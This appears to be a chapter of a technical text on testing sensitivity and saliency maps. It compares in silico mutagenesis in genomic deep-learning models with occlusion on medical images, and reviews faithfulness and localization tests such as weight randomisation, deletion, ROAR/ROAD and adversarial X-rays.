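### Three changes at every position

In silico mutagenesis changes the letters in the computer, one at a time. Write *x* for the sequence and *f* for the model's output:

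1. Run the model on the original sequence and store *f*(*x*).
2. Replace the letter at position *i* with another letter *b* and run the model again.
3. Record Δ(*i*, *b*) = *f*(*x* with *b* at *i*) − *f*(*x*).
4. Do the same for the other two letters, restore the original and move to the next position.

A 1,000-letter sequence needs 3,000 runs, plus one for the original. That takes 30 seconds at 100 runs a second. The subtraction is the reverse of the one for occlusion, so a *negative* number here means the original letter supported the prediction.

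Suppose a model predicts how strongly an invented protein binds to the sequence CGTCAT. The table shows all 18 changes.

| New letter | 1: C | 2: G | 3: T | 4: C | 5: A | 6: T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | −1.8 | −2.1 | −1.9 | – | 0.1 |
| C | – | −2.0 | −0.6 | – | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| G | 0.1 | – | −2.2 | −2.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| T | −0.1 | −1.9 | – | −1.8 | −0.4 | – |

Changing the first or last letter hardly affects the score. Any change to the G at position 2 or the C at position 4 lowers it by about 2, so the prediction depends on both. At position 3, T scores highest, but C is also acceptable. At position 5, the model predicts that a G would make the protein bind more strongly. This sequence therefore contains a slightly weaker version of the model's ideal motif, GTCG.

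Many displays reduce each column to one number, which can hide the effects at position 5. Its three effects average 0.0, the same as for the two letters that do nothing. Keeping the full table, or at least the largest rise and fall, is better.

*DeepFun* (2021) scanned 200 letters around a variant associated with ulcerative colitis, where some people have a G and others an A. In the version with the A, changes in and around the letters TGACTCAGCA lowered the predicted binding of the protein NFE2. A database of binding motifs lists that pattern for NFE2, so the scan recovered a known pattern. This is a useful positive control, but one example can't show how often such scans work.

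### From DeepBind to AlphaGenome

Two systems from 2015, DeepBind and DeepSEA, established the method for deep networks. DeepBind has a separate model for each protein and scores short sequences. Its "mutation map" combines a table like the one above, in colour, with a row of letters whose heights show their importance. One map covers part of the promoter of *LDLR*, a gene that helps clear cholesterol from the blood. Known disease mutations in a binding site there all lowered the predicted binding.

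*Artificial intelligence-based approaches for the detection and prioritization of genomic mutations* describes how DeepSEA reads 1,000 DNA letters centred on a variant and compares its predictions for the sequence with and without the variant. It predicts 919 laboratory profiles at once, including protein binding and how accessible the DNA is. It expresses each effect as a log₂ fold change, so 1 means a doubling and −1 a halving.

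*Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* describes two related tests from the same period. One replaced a sliding window of the sequence with random letters, similar to occlusion with a noise fill. Replacing a motif this way tests whether the prediction for that sequence depends on it. The other test inserted a known motif into the middle of many sequences and measured the change in predicted accessibility, which tests whether the motif is enough to change the prediction in other sequences.

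Later models read much longer sequences. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that reads about a million letters and predicts 5,930 human profiles, some of them letter by letter. Its predecessors Enformer and Borzoi read roughly 200,000 and 500,000 letters and averaged their output over blocks of 128 and 32 letters, respectively. AlphaGenome predicts all its profiles in one run, which takes less than a second on a modern graphics processor. Testing every single-letter change to the input would still take about three million runs, or up to 35 days on one processor, so researchers scan a short window around the variant they are studying.

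Avsec and colleagues did this for a mutation, found in a type of leukaemia, that adds two letters about 7,500 letters away from *TAL1*, a gene that can drive the cancer. In the normal sequence, no single change within 40 letters of that spot affected the predicted activity of *TAL1*. In the mutated sequence, the scan picked out a new motif for a protein called MYB, which earlier laboratory work had identified. It also picked out a second motif nearby that matters only when the mutation is present. The second motif's function is not yet known, so it is a candidate for an experiment.

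### Mutating the same letters in the laboratory

Laboratories can make the same changes in real DNA. Kircher, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Saturation mutagenesis of twenty disease-associated regulatory elements at single base-pair resolution*, did so for 20 promoters and enhancers linked to disease and one other enhancer. They copied each element with a deliberately error-prone process and attached a random tag to each copy. They then linked the copies to a reporter gene and put them into cells. A more active copy produces more RNA carrying its tag, so the ratio of tagged RNA to tagged DNA measures its activity. Since a copy could have several changes, they used regression to estimate the effect of each change.

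They measured 31,243 changes. Only 15% had a clear effect, and 63% of those lowered activity, probably because a random change destroys a binding site more easily than it creates one. When the team repeated the whole experiment for two of the elements, the results correlated with the first set at 0.97 and 0.96.

The computer predictions agreed much less well with the measurements. Across all the elements, DeepSEA did best of the tools compared, but its average rank correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.22. Laboratory noise explains some of this, since predictions were worst for the two elements with the least repeatable measurements. It can't explain all of it, because the repeat experiments for an enhancer near the gene *SORT1* agreed almost perfectly, yet no tool's correlation exceeded 0.33.

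The comparison was difficult for the tools because many of the changes had effects close to zero, so their ranking was largely noise, and because DeepSEA's score was not specific to the type of cell in the experiment. On the easier task of separating the promoter changes with the largest effects from those with little or none, DeepSEA had an average AUC of 0.83.

Still, a model can be very good at its training task and much worse at predicting the effect of a small change. *DeepGeSeq* (2026) reports retraining DeepSEA's network on the original data and reaching an average AUC of 0.93 when predicting the profiles of sequences not used in training. Those sequences differ from each other at hundreds of positions, while the sequences in a mutagenesis experiment differ at one or a few.

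AlphaGenome's predictions had an average correlation of 0.57 with measurements from a public challenge based on laboratory mutagenesis, which corresponds to about a third of the variation in the measured effects. Two earlier models did about equally well. AlphaGenome's correlation rose to 0.65 when Avsec and colleagues fitted a regression that combined many of its outputs. Neither number is directly comparable with DeepSEA's 0.22, which is a rank correlation and ignores whether a change raised or lowered activity.

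Experiments can also test the reason for an effect. Two mutations in the promoter of *TERT*, a gene that helps cancer cells to keep dividing, are among the most common in cancer. DeepBind's mutation maps show that both create a binding site for the protein GABP, as laboratory work had found. Kircher and colleagues measured the stronger of the two, which multiplied the promoter's activity by 4 in kidney cells and by about 7 in brain tumour cells. When they reduced the amount of GABP in the tumour cells by about two thirds, the activity of both mutated promoters fell significantly, which supports the explanation that the mutations act through GABP.

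A map can describe the model correctly even when an experiment contradicts the model's prediction. If the table has −0.8 and the laboratory experiment shows an increase, the table still correctly reports the model's prediction, but that prediction is wrong about the DNA. The experiment can also be misleading, because a short element tested next to a reporter gene may behave differently in its normal place on a chromosome.

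### Letters and pixels

A 224 by 224 grey image has 50,176 pixels. With 256 levels of grey, each pixel has 255 other possible values, which makes about 12.8 million single-pixel changes. Running them all at 100 a second would take a day and a half, which is feasible. The main obstacle is that almost none of these changes means anything clinically, because no disease consists of one brighter pixel.

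A 10 mm nodule on a 35 cm film covers about 30 pixels at this size, and those pixels have to change together in the right pattern. Thirty pixels can take about 10⁷² combinations of grey levels, nearly all of which look like noise, so someone has to choose which combinations to test. Every fill and generator described earlier is a way of making that choice.

Altering DNA involves far fewer choices than altering an image. Each position has only three alternative letters, so a program can try them all. Single-letter changes also occur naturally, and Kircher and colleagues note that any one person's genome contains millions of variants. Every altered sequence is still a possible piece of DNA, whereas an X-ray with a black square in it is not a realistic X-ray.

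A possible sequence may still be unfamiliar to the model. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, point out that developers generally train these models on the reference genome, a single standard sequence. The training data then include many places in the genome but only one version of each, so they don't directly show what happens when one letter changes and everything around it stays the same.

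AlphaGenome's developers partly addressed this with a second round of training. They first trained a set of "teacher" models on laboratory data, then trained a "student" to reproduce the teachers' predictions on randomly mutated sequences. When they left out the mutations, the student's score for predicting whether a variant raises or lowers gene activity fell by 0.06. This resembles retraining an image network on partly masked photographs. But nobody had measured the mutated sequences in a laboratory, so the student learned only its teachers' predictions for them.

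A DNA sequence also differs from an X-ray in that it helps cause what the model predicts, in this case binding, whereas an X-ray is an effect of the disease. Changing a letter of the DNA in a cell can change the binding, but editing an X-ray does nothing to the patient. A sensitivity map of DNA is therefore also a list of predictions about biology, each of which can turn out to be wrong, while a map of an X-ray describes only the model.

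### Sites that hide each other

Like occlusion, in silico mutagenesis can miss features that substitute for each other, as *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* warns. If a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either is enough, changing a letter in one copy hardly affects the score.

Only combined changes can reveal how two sites work together, but *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* (2019) notes that the number of combinations grows rapidly. A 1,000-letter sequence has 3,000 possible single changes, about 4.5 million double changes and about 4.5 billion triple changes. At 100 model runs a second, testing every double change would take about 12 hours, and testing every triple change would take about 17 months.

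The *TAL1* analysis used a method that needs fewer runs than testing every pair of changes. A researcher makes one change of interest and then repeats the ordinary scan. Any letter whose effect differs between the two scans interacts with that change. This takes twice as many runs as a single scan, but it finds only the interactions that involve the chosen change. Researchers found the second motif near *TAL1* this way.

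### Differences between people

A model that captures the effects of single-letter changes should be able to predict which of two people has the more active copy of a gene. Huang, Shuai and colleagues tested this with four models, including Enformer, in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (2023). They used the genomes of 421 people and measurements of gene activity in each person's cells. They chose 3,259 genes whose activity was known to vary with nearby DNA variants, inserted each person's single-letter variants into the reference sequence and ran the models.

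The models were reasonably good at ranking different genes within one person. Enformer's average rank correlation was 0.55. But when Huang and colleagues compared people one gene at a time, the correlations were centred near zero for all four models.

Both results can be true. Suppose one gene produces about 1,000 units of RNA in everybody, give or take 50, and another produces about 10, give or take 2. A model that always predicts 1,000 and 10 ranks the genes perfectly but does not predict who is above average for either.

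For some genes, even ones with strong and well-established genetic effects, the correlation was strongly negative, meaning that a model predicted high activity in the people who had low activity. The models also agreed more on the size of the correlation than on its direction. For a gene called *SNHG5*, three of them had strong negative correlations and the fourth had a positive one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models often identify variants that affect activity but get wrong whether they raise or lower it. A mutagenesis map from such a model could therefore highlight the right letter but show the wrong direction of effect.

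Simple linear models, fitted separately to each gene, explained much more of the variation between people than the deep models did, so the data contained predictive information that the deep models missed. The linear models can't replace the deep ones, however, because they learn nothing that applies to a new gene or a new variant. Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023) reported shortcomings in deep models the same year, in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*.

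Newer models do better on part of this problem. AlphaGenome was tested on variants that statistical analysis had singled out as likely causes of a difference in gene activity. It distinguished those that raise activity from those that lower it with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi. If a researcher keeps only the most confident predictions, so that 90% of the directions are right, AlphaGenome covers 41% of these variants and Borzoi 19%. But predicting the effect of one well-chosen variant is easier than adding up the effects of all the variants around a gene in a real person. Avsec and colleagues say they have not yet tested AlphaGenome on personal genomes, and they call prediction on such genomes a known weakness of these models.

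Another approach is to train models on personal genomes, which directly addresses the lack of variation in the reference genome. Drusinsky and colleagues built Variformer by further training a network on personal genomes paired with measurements of gene activity. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* (2026) also calls this a compelling way to close the gap. However, in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, a preprint from September, Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026) find that the high reported accuracy of popular models comes largely from predicting whether a gene is on or off. They consider personal prediction "far from solved in a disease context".

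### What carries over to images

Some practices from genomics would improve maps of medical images with little extra effort. A mutagenesis table lists the results for the three replacement letters separately, and an image map could do the same for two or three fills.

The double scan can also be applied to medical images. After making an ordinary occlusion map, a developer can make a second map with the most important region still covered. In the film with two areas of pneumonia, the second area would be almost blank on the first map, but on the second map, covering it would lower the probability by 0.80.

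The personal-genome results show that Enformer could rank genes well and still fail to predict how a small DNA difference affects one gene. Similarly, an image classifier with a high AUC across thousands of patients may respond wrongly when one patient's disease grows or shrinks, because the AUC mostly reflects differences between patients. I know of no reason to assume that image models fail as often, but a high AUC alone can't rule it out.

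A biologist who doubts a prediction about one DNA letter can change that letter in a cell and measure the result. Medical imaging has no such laboratory check, because a radiologist can't remove the pneumonia from a patient's lung, leave everything else as it was and repeat the X-ray. The nearest equivalent is a second X-ray of the same patient after treatment, but by then the patient's position, the exposure and the tubes in the picture may have changed too.

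## Testing whether a map describes the model

A sensitivity map can't be checked against a known correct answer. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew what was important to the model wouldn't need a map. But developers can alter the model or the image at will, so they test for things that would have to be true of a faithful map. For example, the map should change when the model's learned weights are removed, and hiding the regions it ranks highest should quickly lower the model's score.

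### Randomising the weights

The quickest way to catch a map that has little to do with the model is to break the model and draw the map again. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*:

1. Make a map of one image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until every weight is random.
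4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original, for example by the rank correlation between their pixels.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about the images. If a trained network's map matches the random network's map, it can't be showing what the trained network learned.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, so they passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values at each layer of the backward pass, hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, hardly changed either. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model, and found them strikingly similar. Edges outline the object in a photograph, so a map that traces them looks sensible whether or not the network has learned anything.

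For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the similarity measure. Both methods multiply by the image (or by its difference from the baseline), so the image remains visible in the map. Suppose four pixels have brightness (0, 0, 0.8, 0.9). If the trained network's gradients are (0.5, −0.2, 1.0, −0.5), the products are (0, 0, 0.8, −0.45). If the random network's gradients are (−0.3, 0.7, −0.9, 0.6), the products are (0, 0, −0.72, 0.54). The two maps rank the pixels identically by absolute value, but in opposite order when the signs are kept. In the experiments, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but people could still make out the photographed bird in the maps. A chest X-ray with black borders would have the same problem, because the product there is zero for any network.

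In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network was no more accurate than chance on new images. They argue that if a map stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it didn't explain the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a map describes the model. A program that turned the weights into a pattern of random dots would pass, because new weights would give new dots. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps have low similarity to those produced after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

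Failing the test doesn't always show that a map misdescribes the model either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. When it used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that random weights may make the network's output less smooth and the gradients noisier, so some of the change in a map could come from that noise.

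*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020; published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021) tested eight kinds of map on chest X-rays. A method passed if the map from the fully randomised network was less similar to the original map than two different patients' maps usually were to each other. Five methods failed on pneumothorax, but only two of those five failed on pneumonia. Guided backpropagation passed on both and the plain gradient failed on pneumothorax, the reverse of the earlier results. A misunderstanding of the test is unlikely to explain the reversal, because Adebayo worked on both studies. The studies used different images and pass marks, so a developer has to run the test on the model and scans in question.

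### Deleting and restoring regions

Deletion tests whether the map identifies the parts of the image that most affect the model's score, which randomisation does not check. The tester removes patches from the image, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and records the score along the way. If the map is right, the score falls early, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the most important patches first, so a larger area is better.

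Suppose a film has a pneumonia probability of 0.90. The tester removes a fifth of the patches at a time:

| Share removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the map | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The random order is essential because you can't interpret an area of 0.33 without knowing the area an uninformative ranking would produce. The test takes little compute (21 runs for steps of 5%) and needs only the model's output, so it also works on a vendor's product.

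The test has to fill in the removed pixels with something, and this fill can lower the score by itself. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect in everyday photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information was therefore still in the remaining pixels, and the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

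### Retraining, and why it isn't enough

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the maps correctly rank the pixels a classifier needs, even the new network should do badly.

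They also checked the idea on artificial data where only 4 of 16 features carried information. Without retraining the model, accuracy dropped quickly even when they removed the 12 useless features first, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the useful features.

Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels on three collections of photographs, and no better than an edge filter. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't beat the random choice either. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better. One squares the gradients before averaging them over noisy copies of the image, and the other takes their variance.

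ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. ROAR also tests a different network from the one the map explains. If a film shows pneumonia and an enlarged heart, and the original model used only the pneumonia, a model retrained with the pneumonia removed may learn to use the heart instead. The map would then score poorly even though it correctly showed what the original model used.

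A less obvious flaw is that the shape or position of the hole can reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task where the classifier detects whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good map marks the object, so the tester removes it. But the retrained network can use the position of the hole to get the answer, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the test wrongly rejects the map.

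They make this precise with mutual information, *I*, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the shape of the removed area and *x′* the image after filling. Then

*I*(*x′*; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x′* | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x′*)

The left side is the information about the class that a retrained network can learn. The first term on the right, which the tester wants to measure, is the information the remaining pixels give once the shape is known. The second is the information the shape gives by itself. The third is the information the shape would add for someone who already has the filled image.

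In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels carry no information about the side, so the first term is 0. The hole's shape determines the side, and both sides are equally common, so the second term is 1 bit. If the fill is a flat colour, the shape is visible in the filled image, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill is so good that the hole is invisible, the third term is 1 bit and the total is 0, as it should be.

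Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD ("remove and debias"), which fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, making the removal hard to detect. They found that the original network then gives much the same results as a retrained one, so ROAD skips the retraining and saves up to 99% of the computation. With ROAD, the ranking of methods also depends less on whether the tester removes the most or the least important pixels first.

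On a scan, averaging neighbouring pixels has the same weakness as inpainting, because both fill a hole in the middle of a large area of pneumonia with more pneumonia.

Both tests also favour blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the model or the data, which can't add information about the model but often improved the ROAR score. They attribute this to a bias towards spatially blurry masks, and found the same pattern with ROAD. The bias probably arises because a few scattered missing pixels can be estimated from those next to them, but a whole missing block can't. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, so some of that success may come from the same bias.

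### A worked case in breast MRI

The study by Poolpol and colleagues, the source of the Grad-CAM scores in an earlier section, shows how much the result of a deletion test can depend on how patches are removed. The dataset has 1,022 MRI samples of single breasts, labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant, and the team tested the maps on 116 samples set aside for this. They compared seven kinds of map. Five explain a particular class: Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, which the section on gradients described, and Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR, which combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for four ways of removing a patch, where lower is better.

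| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| GMAR (two versions) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.445 and 0.447 |

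Attention masking removes the patch from the transformer's computation instead of covering it in the image. The paper reports two different GMAR scores for this test, the one shown here and 0.412. The second is also Grad-SAM's score, so it may be a copying error.

With black squares, every method scores between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scores 0.355. A tester who used only these scores would conclude that the maps are no better than a random order. With attention masking, the methods score between 0.336 and 0.447, well below the 0.512 for a random order.

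The scores of the two best maps barely differ between columns, and most of the change is in the random row. A model that gave the same three probabilities for every scan would have an average confidence of 0.333 over the three classes, because the probabilities add up to 1. The random order's score of 0.355 is very close to that, which suggests that the first few black squares reduced the model's confidence almost to this level wherever they fell. If so, no map could do much better than random.

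Attention maps need a separate comparison because they aren't specific to a class. Under attention masking, where lower scores are better, the map from the last layer scored 0.407 and Grad-CAM scored 0.336. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes to make them equally unspecific, Grad-CAM's score rose to 0.475, so its lead had come from its maps being specific to one class.

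Grad-CAM also scored highest on insertion, at 0.637, followed by gradient attention rollout at 0.621, while a random order scored 0.505. On deletion, gradient attention rollout scored slightly better than Grad-CAM when the team counted only the first 30% of patches removed. The confidence intervals of the two methods overlap throughout, so it is unclear which is better.

The proof that HiResCAM's map is exact for some convolutional networks doesn't cover this transformer, so it doesn't conflict with HiResCAM's result. Grad-CAM's maps were also more diffuse in the malignant example the paper shows, which could have helped them if attention masking favors blurry maps. Song and colleagues demonstrated that bias for ROAR and ROAD, but not for attention masking.

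### Training the model twice

Two networks with the same design, trained on the same X-rays from different random starting points, are usually about equally accurate. Arun and colleagues expected a trustworthy method to give similar maps for both, and called this repeatability. They called the same comparison between two designs, an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet-121, reproducibility. Their other two criteria were weight randomisation and localization, which the next section covers.

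They measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 if the pictures are identical. A method passed if it scored above 0.5. For comparison, they trained pairs of networks solely to outline the disease or draw a box around it.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to mark the disease | 0.98 | 0.80 |
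| XRAI, the most repeatable map | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad, the least repeatable map | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Only two of the eight methods passed the repeatability test for pneumothorax, and none passed the reproducibility test. All eight failed at least one of the four criteria.

The results for XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions using integrated gradients, show why these criteria need to be considered together. XRAI was the most repeatable method and the best at locating the disease, but it failed the weight randomisation test on both datasets. A map that depends largely on the image will look the same for two networks, so even an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, would get a perfect repeatability score of 1.

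A map can also fall below the pass mark for repeatability and still be faithful to its model. If one network learned to recognise pneumothorax from the edge of the lung and the other from chest tubes, faithful maps of the two should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two models need not have the same explanation. The outlining networks had an easier task because their training showed them exactly what to draw. A repeatability score of 0.18 still matters to a hospital, because the map may look completely different after a routine retraining even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

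### X-rays altered to mislead

Researchers can also test a map on one model by changing the image very slightly. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods for two kinds of failure, using two networks trained to recognise five findings on chest X-rays.

For the first, they searched for a faint change to the X-ray that reversed the prediction but left the map unchanged. In one example, the probability of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) fell from 67% to 2%, while the maps hardly changed. Across the 202 test X-rays, the AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, while the maps' structural similarity to the originals was between 0.76 and 0.88.

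In the second test, they altered each X-ray until the map's colours shifted to a square in the top right corner, while keeping the prediction the same. The AUC stayed at 0.88, and the new maps resembled the square (similarity of 0.65 to 0.94) more than they resembled the original maps (0.32 to 0.54).

They summarise both experiments with the prediction-saliency correlation. For each image *i*, with prediction *p*ᵢ and map *m*ᵢ before the alteration and *p*ᵢ′ and *m*ᵢ′ after it, they calculate

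PSC = correlation over all images of JS(*p*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ′) and JS(*m*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ′)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A value of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation, in which a larger change in the prediction always comes with a larger change in the map. No method got above 0.26 in the first experiment or 0.13 in the second.

The experiments altered the X-rays to separate the map from the prediction, so a low correlation was almost guaranteed. In the second experiment, the predictions barely changed, so they couldn't correlate meaningfully with anything. The experiments prove that some X-rays produce misleading maps, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary X-rays.

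The first requirement is also too strict for some maps. If the logit is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient is the same for every image, so a small change to the image can reverse the prediction while the gradient map stays identical and correct. The requirement is more reasonable for integrated gradients, because its values must add up to the change in the score from the baseline. A fall from 67% to 2% lowers the logit by 4.6, and with a fixed baseline the map's total must fall by the same amount. However, the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares distributions that each sum to 1, so it doesn't measure the change in the total, and a reader can't see that change in a map with rescaled colours.

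Zhang and colleagues also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor. Because they couldn't inspect it, they designed the alterations on three networks of their own and fed the altered images to the prototype. Its average AUC over four findings dropped by 8.6%, while the similarity of its maps stayed above 0.88. This is much weaker evidence than the near-total collapse of their own networks, since a modest change in the predictions may warrant only a modest change in the maps. But it does show that alterations designed on one model can affect another that outsiders can't inspect.

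In a reader study, two radiologists tried to pick the altered X-ray in each of 270 pairs, after practising on 150 labelled pairs. One was right 121 times (45%) and the other 63 times (23%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alterations are hard to spot and that the more experienced reader was better at it. But guessing would give about 135 correct answers, and 63 is far too low to be chance. Unless readers could leave pairs unanswered, the second reader must have noticed some difference and usually mistaken the altered X-ray for the original.

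### Comparing the map with an occlusion map

The most direct check is to make an occlusion map of the same image and see whether it ranks the regions in the same order as the map being tested. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applies this check to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Developers often offer attention maps as explanations of these replies.

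The researchers asked the models whether particular findings were present on chest X-rays. They made the attention map from the attention weights from the last piece of text to each part of the image. To make the occlusion map, they greyed out each cell of a 16 by 16 grid in turn and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell, which took 256 runs per X-ray. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two maps.

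| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion effects |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.10 |
| MedGemma-4B, fine-tuned in five layers | −0.05 |
| MedGemma-4B, fine-tuned in all layers | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (8 by 8 grid) | −0.12 |
| LLaVA-RAD-7B | +0.14 |

A faithful map would have a clearly positive correlation. The four negative correlations are statistically reliable but tiny, and even −0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the ranks. Attention therefore gives almost no information about what happens when a region is hidden, and it would be wrong to treat the cold regions of these maps as the important ones.

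The one positive figure is misleading, because LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Its answers depended very little on the image, so any map had very little to explain. Testing a vision-language model without the image takes a single run per question, and it makes sense to do this before drawing any map.

Other kinds of map did no better. When Sadanandan and Behzadan used the size of each occlusion effect and ignored its direction, integrated gradients had correlations of −0.21 to −0.28 for the three MedGemma versions, and RISE had a correlation of about 0.01. The RISE result raises doubts about using occlusion as the benchmark, because RISE also works by hiding parts of the image and should agree with occlusion to some extent. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that the models barely respond to random masks, which makes the RISE maps almost uniform. But if most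 cells hardly affect the answer, their order in the occlusion map is also mostly noise, and even a perfect map would correlate weakly with it. Comparing two occlusion maps of the same film, made with slightly shifted grids, would show how high the correlation could go.

Two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers served as positive controls, to show that a good map can pass the tests. Their Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did. However, the published occlusion correlations cover only the vision-language models, so the controls don't validate the occlusion comparison. On the insertion test, one classifier scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. This 0.024 difference was statistically significant, but the differences for the vision-language models also reached 0.024 in size, so the contrast is less sharp than the paper suggests.

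There are other reasons for caution. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the MedGemma versions were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. In a separate check, Sadanandan and Behzadan found no positive correlation with other fills, but the main results all come from using grey squares, which have the usual drawbacks of a flat fill. The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

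CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist with 3 billion parameters, doesn't expose the attention weights needed for a map. Sadanandan and Behzadan instead tested it by hiding the area that radiologists had boxed and comparing the effect with that of hiding a random area of the same size, which took only a few runs per X-ray. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the boxed area weakened the model's answer more than hiding a random area did, by 0.57 with a grey fill and 0.69 with a blur. On PadChest, the dataset behind the table, the difference was 0.04 and could easily be chance. The model apparently used the diseased area in VinDr-CXR but not in PadChest.

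## Testing whether a map falls on the disease

Once experts have outlined the disease on a set of scans, anyone can compare a map with those outlines without running the model again. Localization is therefore much easier to measure than faithfulness.

### Overlap and hit rate

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. The software keeps every pixel of the map above some threshold, which gives a highlighted region *P*. It then compares *P* with the experts' region *G*:

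IoU = area in both *P* and *G* / area in *P* or *G* or both

The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions don't overlap. The other common measure, the pointing game, uses only the map's highest-valued pixel. If that pixel lies inside the experts' outline, the film counts as a hit. The hit rate is the share of films that are hits.

Suppose a lesion is 20 by 20 pixels and the map highlights a 40 by 40 square that contains it. The overlap is 400 pixels out of 1,600, so the IoU is only 0.25, but the film still counts as a hit if the hottest pixel lies on the lesion. A map can also have a higher IoU and miss. If it highlights a 20 by 20 square that sits 5 pixels too far to the right, the two regions share 300 of the 500 pixels they cover together and the IoU is 0.60, but the film is a miss if the hottest pixel lies in the 5-pixel strip beyond the lesion.

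*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a model that drafts radiology reports, calls overlap "the wrong yardstick for an attention map", because a model can attend to the right area without tracing the lesion's edge. That objection is reasonable if the map only has to direct a reader's eye. But chance inflates the hit rate for large findings, because a point placed at random lands in a region that fills a fifth of the film one time in five and almost never lands on a small nodule.

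### Seven kinds of map against radiologists

The best-known test of this kind on chest X-rays is CheXlocalize, which Saporta and colleagues published in 2022. They trained networks of three designs on CheXpert, a large public collection, and made maps for ten findings with seven methods. The methods were Grad-CAM and two of its variants (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), integrated gradients, occlusion, and two that pass the score back through the network using their own rules (DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation). Each map came from an ensemble of 30 networks.

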